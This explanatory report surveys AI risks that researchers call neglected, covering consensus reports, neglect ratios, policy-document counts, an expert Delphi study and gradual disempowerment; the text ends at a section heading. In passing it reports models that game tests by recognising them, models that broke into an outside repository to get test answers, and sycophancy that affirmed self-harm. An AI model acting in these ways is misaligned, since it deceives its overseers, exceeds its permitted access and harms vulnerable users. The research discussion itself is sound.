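# AI risks that safety researchers say are neglected, and ways to find such gaps early

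## What makes an AI risk hypothesis neglected

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or the unintended effects of its spread through society. There are too few of them to study every risk. Some of them argue that the field has divided its effort badly, and that certain plausible and serious threats get hardly any work. To judge that claim, we need to know what the threat is, how much work it gets, and how much it should get, which is by far the hardest of the three to establish.

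A *threat model* describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. For example, training a chatbot on users' approval makes it prone to agree with people, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. A distressed user describes a delusion, the chatbot affirms it over weeks of conversation, and the user acts on it. The conditions are a vulnerable user, long enough conversations, and no monitoring. A *risk hypothesis* is the claim that a threat model is plausible enough to deserve work. In this example, it is the claim that sycophancy will hurt enough people that developers should test for it before they release a model.

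*Attention* means the papers, staff, money and rules that go to a risk. A company that pays two people to write sycophancy tests is giving the risk attention, and so is a regulator that requires such tests. A risk is *neglected* when it gets less attention than its likelihood, severity and tractability (how far work would reduce the risk) justify. A risk that gets little attention is therefore not neglected if it is too unlikely to deserve more. Sycophancy seems to have been neglected in early 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. It also cites research on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply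 almost six months before mainstream journalists covered the phenomenon.

### What the field agrees on

The *safety consensus* is the set of risks and research priorities on which the field's joint reports, company frameworks and main funders largely agree. The Singapore document is the most recent broad account of it. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a two-day scientific meeting with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and several government safety institutes. The document updates a 2025 edition and draws research proposals from other joint reports and priority lists. The draft went to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and was revised over several rounds before publication in July.

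Casper and Mindermann sort technical safety research into four areas:

- **Risk assessment** means measuring what a system can do and estimating the harm that might follow, for instance by testing whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack.
- **Development** means specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and verifying the result.
- **Control** means monitoring a system once it is running and intervening when it goes wrong.
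- **Societal resilience** means society's ability to withstand and recover from failures and misuse that nobody prevented, through such things as faster software patching and shared incident reports.

The writers added resilience as a separate area because a year of growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough.

They call three research priorities critical in light of the past year. One is misuse, especially cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and help with biological or chemical weapons. New AI capabilities raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The third is better tests and controls for AI that undermines its own oversight, for example by recognising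 a test and behaving differently during it. A companion report covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision.

AI policy research is out of scope. This matters when searching for gaps because a risk whose main remedy is a law or a limit on somebody's power has little place in a list of technical problems, even if the risk is likely.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this picture. Published in February, it summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include risks to labour markets and human autonomy. It also tabulates twelve company safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will identify and manage severe risks from their best models.

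| Risk | Casper and Mindermann | Bengio and colleagues | Twelve company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical priority | Own section | 11 list it |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Critical priority | Own section | 11 list them |
| AI escaping human control | Critical priority | Own section | 3 list loss of control or misalignment; 6 more list related abilities, such as automating AI research |
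| Sexual deepfakes | Critical priority | Part of the section on AI-generated content | 1 lists child sexual exploitation |
| Job losses | A passing mention, as hard to forecast | Own section | None |

The agreement is close on weapons and hacking but much looser on sexual deepfakes, which are already common and which the company frameworks barely cover. The company column also goes out of date quickly. The table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The frameworks also helped create the consensus. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the policy's third version, says one original goal of such policies was to work toward consensus on AI risks and to tie capabilities to threat models.

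### Where "consensus" overstates the agreement

Contributors to the Singapore document took part as individuals, and Casper and Mindermann concede that not all of them agree on how to rank the research objectives, which is a major limitation for a document about priorities. The two joint reports are also not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs one and sits on the steering committee of the other, Casper and Mindermann worked on both, and the Singapore writers drew on the International Report. Some of the agreement between the reports therefore reflects their shared contributors. Government commitment is also limited. The experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations to advise on the International Report gave only technical feedback, and the published list of nominating countries does not include the United States.

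People can also agree that a problem deserves research but disagree widely about how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts finding it implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as an outcome. In February they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. But in September a United Nations scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs reported that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, to find the test's answers.

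That shift is partly a change of definition. The UN panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The February definition required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The breach probably would not have qualified under that definition, because people did eventually stop it.

### A neglect ratio, and what it leaves out

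A simple number makes complaints about neglect easier to compare:

neglect ratio = share of estimated harm ÷ share of attention

A ratio of 1 means that attention is in proportion to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk accounts for 2% of the expected harm from AI and gets 0.2% of the attention. That gives a ratio of 10. But if informed people's estimates of the harm share range from 0.2% to 5%, the ratio ranges from 1 (no neglect) to 25 (gross neglect). Researchers can measure attention roughly, with some trouble, by counting papers and money. The harm share is mostly a matter of judgement, and all of its uncertainty carries over into the ratio. A Delphi study, a survey in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, can give a rough estimate of it.

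A claim that a risk is neglected has to specify who neglects it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares harms in a database of AI incidents with the risks that researchers list and those that developers name in their model documentation. Malicious use makes up over 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. If mentions stand in for attention, the ratio of harm to attention is about 1.3 for researchers and 5.5 for developers. For overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, the shares are 2%, 7% and 0.6%, so the ratio is about 0.3 for researchers and over 3 for developers. The 0.3 doesn't show that researchers give these risks too much attention, because an incident database covers only the past and a catastrophe that has never happened would score zero. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* reasonably treats the researchers' interest as forward-thinking.

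Even a well-measured neglect ratio is not enough to decide which risk the next researcher should work on, because risks also differ in tractability. Suppose that each doubling of attention to a risk prevents the same extra amount of harm, which is one common way to model diminishing returns. If *h* is the risk's share of harm, *a* is its share of attention and *t* is its tractability, the harm prevented grows as *t* × *h* × ln(*a*). The gain from a little more attention is the derivative with respect to *a*, *t* × *h* / *a*, which is tractability times the neglect ratio. With invented numbers again, a risk with a ratio of 10 and a tractability of 0.01 gives 0.1, while one with a ratio of 2 and a tractability of 0.1 gives 0.2, so the less neglected risk is the better one to work on.

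Logarithmic returns are an assumption. Returns could fall faster than that if the few people working on a problem have already done most of the useful work. They could also rise at first if a subject needs tools and data before anybody can make progress. Some problems may need something other than more research. Casper and Mindermann judge the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, and they put the bottleneck at standards, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove, so a low count of papers on those subjects would be a poor reason to commission more.

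A risk can also receive more attention than it appears to. Developers have reasons to keep important information proprietary, so outsiders cannot count all of their safety work. Other work goes under a different name. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control of events, and they treat similar scenarios partly under "human autonomy". Passive loss of control overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment, people's slow loss of influence as AI replaces them. A search for any one of these phrases would miss papers that use only the others. If counting this hidden or differently named work raised the invented 0.2% to 0.4%, the ratio of 10 would fall to 5.

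Some omissions reflect a division of labour between reports. The 2025 International Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and cited the UN panel as a complement. The panel's first report, in July, covered risks to human rights, social systems and the environment, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*.

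### Good reasons to ignore a risk

Many risk hypotheses get little attention for good reason. The threat model may be missing a step, or depend on something that no plausible system could do. The harm may be small, or existing institutions may already handle it well. A hypothesis can also be too vague for any result to count against it, which leaves researchers little to do.

Weak evidence is the most common reason, and it is harder to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that leaves out loss of control as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company argues that studies of such dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear threat models. The reviewers wanted the company to cite the studies and explain what was wrong with them, which seems fair. But this kind of objection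 is legitimate, and anyone who proposes a neglected risk should expect it.

Declining to fund a subject because its methods are immature can become circular, since a subject that nobody funds will have immature methods. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Casper and Mindermann add that waiting for clear evidence can lead people to systematically neglect certain risks.

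Sometimes the tests used could not have detected the harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that build up over a history of use, when assessors look mainly at vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. For example, a thousand acceptable answers do not show that a year of daily use is safe. The paper does not rank slow harms above existential threats, and it asks assessors to specify an adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use before they call a change in a user harmful.

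This report discusses a hypothesis if a named researcher or group has explained its mechanism and argued, preferably in 2025 or 2026, that it gets too little attention. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, argues that safety work overlooks addiction to AI and the loss of skills through using it. The general category of AI-assisted cyberattacks does not qualify, because safety researchers already treat it as a top risk. This rule admits hypotheses that may turn out to be wrong, favours people who publish, and misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

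The evidence for these hypotheses comes in different kinds. Counts and surveys measure interest and opinion, not harm. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) tallies risk categories and gives AI consciousness, morality and welfare a count of 3, compared with 120 for instrumental goals (subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that serve almost any aim). Researchers can use argument to show that a mechanism is coherent and which assumptions it needs, but seldom how likely it is. They can use experiments to establish that something happens under conditions they chose, but then have to ask whether those conditions resemble the world. Observation of deployed systems gives the most direct evidence that a harm is real, but only after people have been exposed, and it often leaves open whether the AI was the cause.

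## Counts of attention compared with expert ratings of severity

Measures of attention and harm are easiest to compare when they use the same list of risks. The AI Risk Repository, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts AI risks into 24 categories. Members of the group have used those categories to count which risks US government documents mention. With colleagues at the University of Queensland, they have also used them to ask 272 experts how severe each risk could become.

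The results support the claim that US federal documents on AI give very little space to power centralisation, although the experts thought it almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. It is much less clear whether AI safety researchers neglect it too, because the group counted documents, not researchers' time or grants.

### What the risk repository counts

The repository's compilers look for published frameworks that divide AI risks into types, copy each type into a database, and assign it to the category that fits best. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. The fourth, in December 2025, had more than 1,700 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

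In the 2024 version, even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks identified across all the frameworks, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the frameworks attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, and placed 65% in deployment and only 10% in development. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told ITPro that the team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk and overlooked others of similar importance.

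The number of entries is a poor guide to how much attention a risk gets. Nine frameworks that joined the database in April 2025 added about 600 entries, while the nine that joined in December added about 200. Roughly a third of the database therefore comes from nine documents that happen to divide risks finely. A framework that splits cyberattacks into twelve kinds adds twelve entries instead of one. Counting how many frameworks mention a risk avoids this problem, but it gives a single sentence the same weight as a chapter. Listing a risk also takes almost no effort, so even a perfect count would be weak evidence of who is working on what.

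The lists show that some supposedly overlooked subjects have reached the literature. The December additions include a paper that treats gradual loss of control as one of six catastrophic risks, and a large research agenda on language models that covers safety failures among several AI agents. People have therefore thought about these risks, though it could still be true that few act on them.

### Which risks US federal documents mention

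Laws and official guidance usually reflect more commitment than a list of risks does. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how fully each of about 1,000 documents covered each of the 24 risks. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. The fewest documents covered AI welfare, multi-agent risks (harms that arise from AI systems interacting), the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation, and environmental harm. The most documents covered security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency.

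Most of these documents come from the US federal government, so the pattern is weak evidence about the rest of the world. The model also tended to count a document as covering a risk when the text only used the language of governance. This error inflates counts, so it can't explain why some are so low, but it may exaggerate the lead of governance failure over the other risks.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked more closely at the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Many are bills that never became law. For each risk, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a document 1 point for no coverage, 2 for a brief mention, and 3 for a clear description of measures against the risk, which typically takes at least a paragraph. The team chose this model after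 comparing several with human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a task with more than 16,000 separate judgements.

Security vulnerabilities in AI systems come up in 332 of the documents, almost half. Governance failure comes up in 267 and competition between AI developers or states in 251. Power centralisation comes up in 21, the devaluation of human effort in 16, multi-agent risks in 9, and AI welfare in none. Only one of the 21 documents on power centralisation and one of the nine on multi-agent risks describe measures in any detail. Coverage of the other risks is often brief too, since for every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it reach the top score.

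The count for cyberattacks is uncertain. The main results list 112 documents in the category for cyberattacks and weapons and 160 in the one for fraud and scams, but an appendix swaps the two categories' definitions. The count for cyberattacks and weapons is 112 if the mistake is only in the appendix, or 160 if the model used the swapped definitions. Either number is far higher than the count for power centralisation.

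A risk may be missing from these documents even if the government hasn't ignored it, because AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Competition law, for example, restrains a dominant company whether or not it sells AI, so the 21 documents understate what the government can do about concentrated economic power. This explanation is weaker for multi-agent risks. Hung and colleagues point out that it is still unsettled who is responsible when interactions between agents cause harm. Where no older body of law fills that gap, a vague mention in these documents leaves nobody clearly responsible.

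The count also weights all documents equally, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order, and it stops in January 2026. Several of the enacted documents took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days, so the corpus partly reflects what worried lawmakers before AI agents came into wide use.

AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones appears in just 38 of the 684 documents, the same number as environmental harm. Yet the Singapore Consensus shows that this is one of the central concerns of AI safety research. Lawmakers and researchers attend to different risks, and one group may neglect a risk that the other focuses on, so we should be cautious about using these results as evidence about the AI safety field.

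### How the expert panel rated the risks

The severity ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with three rounds. In September 2025 each expert rated risks and could give reasons. In October, and again in November, the experts saw how the whole group had answered, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known participant to sway the rest, and the feedback lets people who misread a definition correct themselves. A Delphi study does not require agreement, and the experts still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe after the final round.

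The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes them as a mixture of professors, government policymakers, risk managers from banks and other large companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. About 4% worked at a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

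Each expert rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030, once under each of two scenarios. In the *business as usual* scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the *pragmatic mitigations* scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, which the researchers deliberately did not specify.

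A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level on any of ten scales. The top levels included more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and a worldwide collapse of democracy.

Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to dangerous capabilities, a category that covers harm AI could do through abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether by misuse or by accident. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, power centralisation at 18.0%, and competition between developers or states at 16.6%.

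Mitigation lowered every risk, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment.

The size of the drop gives a rough idea of how tractable each risk is. The estimate fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and by about 39% for power centralisation. One panellist said power centralisation is hard to reduce because the organisations building AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits, and technical measures do little to change that. But these differences are modest, and two experts who agreed about everything else could give different answers because they imagined different policies.

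#### How far to trust the percentages

The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks for governing risk. Saeri and colleagues cite American guidelines for dams as their examples. Engineers can learn from a long record of dam failures, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

The percentages are also averages over experts who disagreed sharply. As an invented example, suppose nine experts give a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and one gives it 75%. The average is 12%, which would put the risk above the 10% line even though nine of the ten experts placed it well below. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. They describe the 10% line as a reference point for comparing risks, not a threshold with special meaning.

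The way experts were selected probably raised their ratings. Some nominated themselves for the study, and people who specialise in a danger may do so because it worries them. Only 34 people, the fewest for any risk, rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% after mitigation. A larger group less invested in the subject might have rated it lower.

The risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because they overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding the two would count it twice. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but the experts never made that estimate.

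In one question, the experts on the panel picked up to three risks that most concerned them from all 24, regardless of which subjects they claimed expertise in. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and power centralisation came second, at 23.5%. This suggests that worry about power centralisation extends beyond specialists, but doesn't prove it, because the 80 panel members who claimed expertise in the subject outnumber those who chose it.

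Overreliance on AI, by contrast, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. People may worry about it too much, or a scale based on deaths and dollars may poorly capture slow changes in how people think and live. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility for gradual social and economic harms in general.

### Setting the counts beside the ratings

Hung and colleagues make a comparison of their own, but it concerns sectors of the economy. The Delphi panel had also rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 to 5. For each pair of risk and sector, they calculate:

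divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector's share of documents on that risk

For example, the experts rated the finance sector extremely vulnerable to fraud, a 5, which the formula converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. To get one score for a sector, Hung and colleagues square its 24 divergences, average them and take the square root, which makes a few large gaps count for more than many small ones. Finance and insurance had the largest overall divergence, and the experts rated that sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks.

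The ranking is more informative than the scores. Most documents are narrow, so hardly any sector could appear in every document on a risk, and the formula therefore shows a gap almost everywhere. No document mentions AI welfare, so the share used in the formula is undefined for that category. Hung and colleagues in effect set it to zero, then check the results without the category. AGORA also mostly excludes the extensive regulation of finance and health care that predates AI.

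For whole risks, we can compare the document counts directly with the panel's estimates. The last column below is for the scenario with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it, out of 684 | Documents with detailed measures | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | 84 | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 80 | 11% |
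| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 109 | 5–10% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | 48 | No usable rating |

In the top two rows, weapons and cyberattacks get between five and eight times as many mentions as power centralisation, though the estimated chance of catastrophe is nearly the same. Dividing the chance of catastrophe under business as usual by the number of documents gives a crude version of the neglect ratio, which is between 4.6 and 6.5 times as high for power centralisation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

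The panel's statistical uncertainty does not remove this gap. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and the one for weapons and cyberattacks from 15.1% to 27.5%. If we take the bottom of the first range, the top of the second and the lower document count of 112, power centralisation still comes out 2.3 times as high. But these intervals only account for chance in which experts took part, not for the possibility that the experts are wrong or that the two categories measure different kinds of thing.

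#### A catastrophe can be much smaller than extinction

The top level of the severity scale covers everything from a $100 billion loss to a threat to humanity's existence. A risk with a 12% chance of costing $100 billion therefore gets the same score as one with a 12% chance of killing most people alive. Anyone who cares mainly about extinction can learn little from the ranking.

Slow, ordinary losses may be enough to reach the $100 billion financial threshold. One panellist thought that even with pragmatic measures it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing because some risks already caused more than that much damage a year.

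The estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues point to forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. Participants' probability estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

Power centralisation is also defined too broadly. The experts rated the "concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. This covers both a handful of companies growing extremely rich and a small group using AI to take over a government. The severity scale included a worldwide authoritarian lock-in, so some experts probably had a seizure of power in mind, but others may have been thinking of wealth. We therefore can't infer from the 18% how likely they thought a coup was. The two risks also need quite different remedies, since a competition authority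 might break up a monopoly but could do little to stop a coup.

#### The panel was wider than the AI safety field

Many panelists came from corporate risk management, AI ethics or public policy. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the panel's five most severe risks or its five most common concerns. A panel of only loss-of-control researchers would probably have ranked it higher, and might have ranked false information, which came fifth by severity, much lower.

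Suppose a safety researcher spends all their time on AI that deceives its developers and none on power centralisation. If they share the panel's estimates, they may be neglecting power centralisation. If they think deceptive AI is fifty times as dangerous as power centralisation, their choice is consistent, and the argument should be about their estimates. The Delphi study gives them a reason to reconsider, since a broad group of informed people disagrees with them, but it does not show that their priorities are mistaken.

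#### Laws are not research, and names change

To say that researchers neglect a subject, we would have to count the research on it. Keyword searches miss work that goes by other names, and successful safety work tends to stop being called safety work. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and is now a standard step in building commercial chatbots. Counting only papers that describe themselves as AI safety would miss much of the current work on it. But a search for "interpretability" would include a lot of machine learning research unrelated to preventing serious harm.

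A count of AI safety papers is especially likely to understate the attention paid to power centralisation. Economists write about market concentration, political scientists about coups and democratic decline, and lawyers about antitrust. Some of this work bears directly on the risk, but little of it would turn up in a search for AI safety papers. Including all of it could overstate the attention, since a large literature on coups might contain almost nothing about what changes when AI can do the work of soldiers and officials.

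Counts of grants and staff would come closer to measuring effort, but a single large grant can make one year look like a boom. Money may also arrive years before the papers it pays for, or years after volunteers and students have started work on a subject. Staff are hard to count by risk, because someone who works on evaluations may study cyberattacks one month and deception the next. If several counts agreed, they would be far more convincing than any one alone.

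### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison fails for AI welfare because none of the ten severity scales covered harm to an AI system. They measured harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human and civil rights scale to AI welfare, which many found difficult. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and warn readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the subject is unimportant.

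The comments show how differently the panellists understood the question. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought that if this was wrong, the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Another worried that people might wrongly come to believe that AI systems have interests and make harmful decisions as a result, and thought catastrophically bad decisions reasonably likely in the 2030s. A third listed the systematic neglect of AI welfare among their three greatest concerns.

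These two threat models call for different work. If AI systems might suffer, researchers need better ways to tell whether they do, while product design and public understanding matter more if people will attribute feelings to systems that have none. Research on consciousness could help with both. The federal count of zero shows that almost nobody in Washington was writing about either danger in AI legislation or guidance before 2026. The low count in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* suggests a similar pattern in research. Whether so little attention amounts to neglect depends on a probability that the Delphi study was not designed to measure.

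Multi-agent risks have a usable rating, but it is unclear what the rating covers. One panellist regarded them as a catalyst for other risks. On this view, agents that invent a private language are a transparency problem, agents that coordinate a cyberattack are a security problem, and progress on those problems will also reduce multi-agent risks. If that is right, the count of nine federal documents understates the attention that multi-agent risks get, because hundreds of documents on security and transparency also help to address them.

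Another panellist thought that interactions among millions of agents could be the main way people lose control. Society would come to depend on a system that nobody designed as a whole and that was too important to switch off. If that is right, the severity rating is the misleading number, because an expert who feared this outcome could have recorded it under multi-agent risks, loss of human agency or AI pursuing its own goals. The 5–10% would then include only part of the danger. The two panellists disagree about whether making each agent safe makes a group safe, which researchers can test by experiment.

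Some hypotheses that safety researchers now put forward also don't fit into any single one of the 24 categories. A secret loyalty, which is a disposition hidden in an AI system to make it serve a particular person or organisation, could fall under security vulnerabilities, power centralisation or misaligned goals. Gradual disempowerment spans loss of human agency (mentioned in 64 federal documents), unemployment and inequality (36), power centralisation (21) and the devaluation of human effort (16). An official could address each of these separately and never consider how they reinforce one another. Saeri and colleagues use gradual disempowerment to try to explain why some risks stayed high after mitigation. People hold power partly because economies and states need their work and consent, and that need may weaken as AI replaces them.

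## Arguments that humans could lose influence without an AI takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a threat model in which humanity permanently loses control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. A version appeared later that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

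Two of the main critics, Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt, accept that most people could lose power because of AI, but they doubt that everyone would, including the governments and companies that control the AI. There is hardly any direct evidence on this question so far.

### How people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's large institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically. They do so partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff, so both have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. People rarely notice this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

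In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, described how AI could end the dependence. Economists often object that comparative advantage will always leave people something to do, because even if machines are better at everything, it can make economic sense to give humans the tasks at which they are least bad. Duvenaud agrees that this guarantees work at some wage. But supervising and correcting a slow, unreliable worker also costs money, and few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. The wage could also fall below what a person needs to live on.

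Competition makes it hard to keep relying on people once machines do better work. Suppose a hospital keeps its human surgeons after machines have become safer. Patients will regard that choice as reckless, and the hospital will lose them to one that uses machines. Duvenaud thinks this can happen throughout the economy even if everybody would prefer to keep people in charge.

The argument also applies to culture. Groups whose beliefs left them unable to work, fight or raise children have tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If machines do the work, write much of what people read and pass ideas to one another, beliefs that are bad for people could spread without this check. Davidson, who doubts much of the rest of the argument, thinks this point is right.

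Duvenaud expects unemployed people who live on a state income to become full-time political campaigners, because lobbying for a bigger payment would be their only way to get richer. Governments would face constant unrest from citizens whose work they no longer needed, and governments that restricted protest would have an advantage over others.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. People with less money have less influence on politics, and a government that needs them less is slower to protect their incomes. Kulveit complains that critics dodge this part of the argument by switching from one institution to another. If he says that people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says that the state will have less reason to, they answer that democratic culture will force it to, and if he says that culture may drift, they point back to the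 economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on an institution whose need for people is also shrinking. The complaint holds only if all three weaken together. If courts, for example, stay independent for reasons unrelated to the need for people, critics can fairly rely on them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Life might improve for a long time first. In published highlights of the same interview, Duvenaud imagines people enjoying luxury apartments and very cheap services while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when land or energy becomes scarce again and humans have to compete for it with machines that use it more productively.

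### A state that no longer lives off wages

Tax revenue in an invented country illustrates the mechanism. The country taxes wages at 35% and capital income, such as profits and rents, at 15%. AI doubles the country's output, while wages fall from 60% of output to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 21 | 14 |
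| Tax from capital | 6 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 27 | 38 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 78% | 37% |

Output has doubled, but the government collects only 41% more revenue. Revenue also grows by less than output in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), an economic model drawing on the gap between labour and capital taxes in the European Union. In that model, the pressure on public budgets increases even if public services stay at the same share of the economy.

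The last row matters most for disempowerment. If every worker went on strike, the government would once have lost at least 78% of its revenue, and probably more, since idle factories earn little. Now it would lose about 37%, because AI keeps the factories running. A government short of money might raise the tax on capital. At a 30% rate, capital would bring in 48, and wages would supply only 23% of total revenue.

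A government may also struggle to collect tax revenue from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI comes from a foreign company. The company charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee and books the income abroad. In the simulation, corporate tax raised almost nothing in the long run and a robot tax missed most of the profit, but a digital levy did raise revenue. A government that relied on such a levy might worry more about the company leaving than about its own citizens going on strike.

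Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation with rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich monarchies with generous public spending, so they are better examples of countries where people have a decent income but little political say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from work. But even oil states need people to police the streets and run the ministries. If AI did those jobs too, no existing country would be a close comparison.

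Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They pay little tax on wages and have no work to withhold, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A defender could plausibly answer that today's workers expect to retire, so pensions still reflect an economy that needs people. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being needed from the effect of having a vote.

### Would owners and leaders lose power too?

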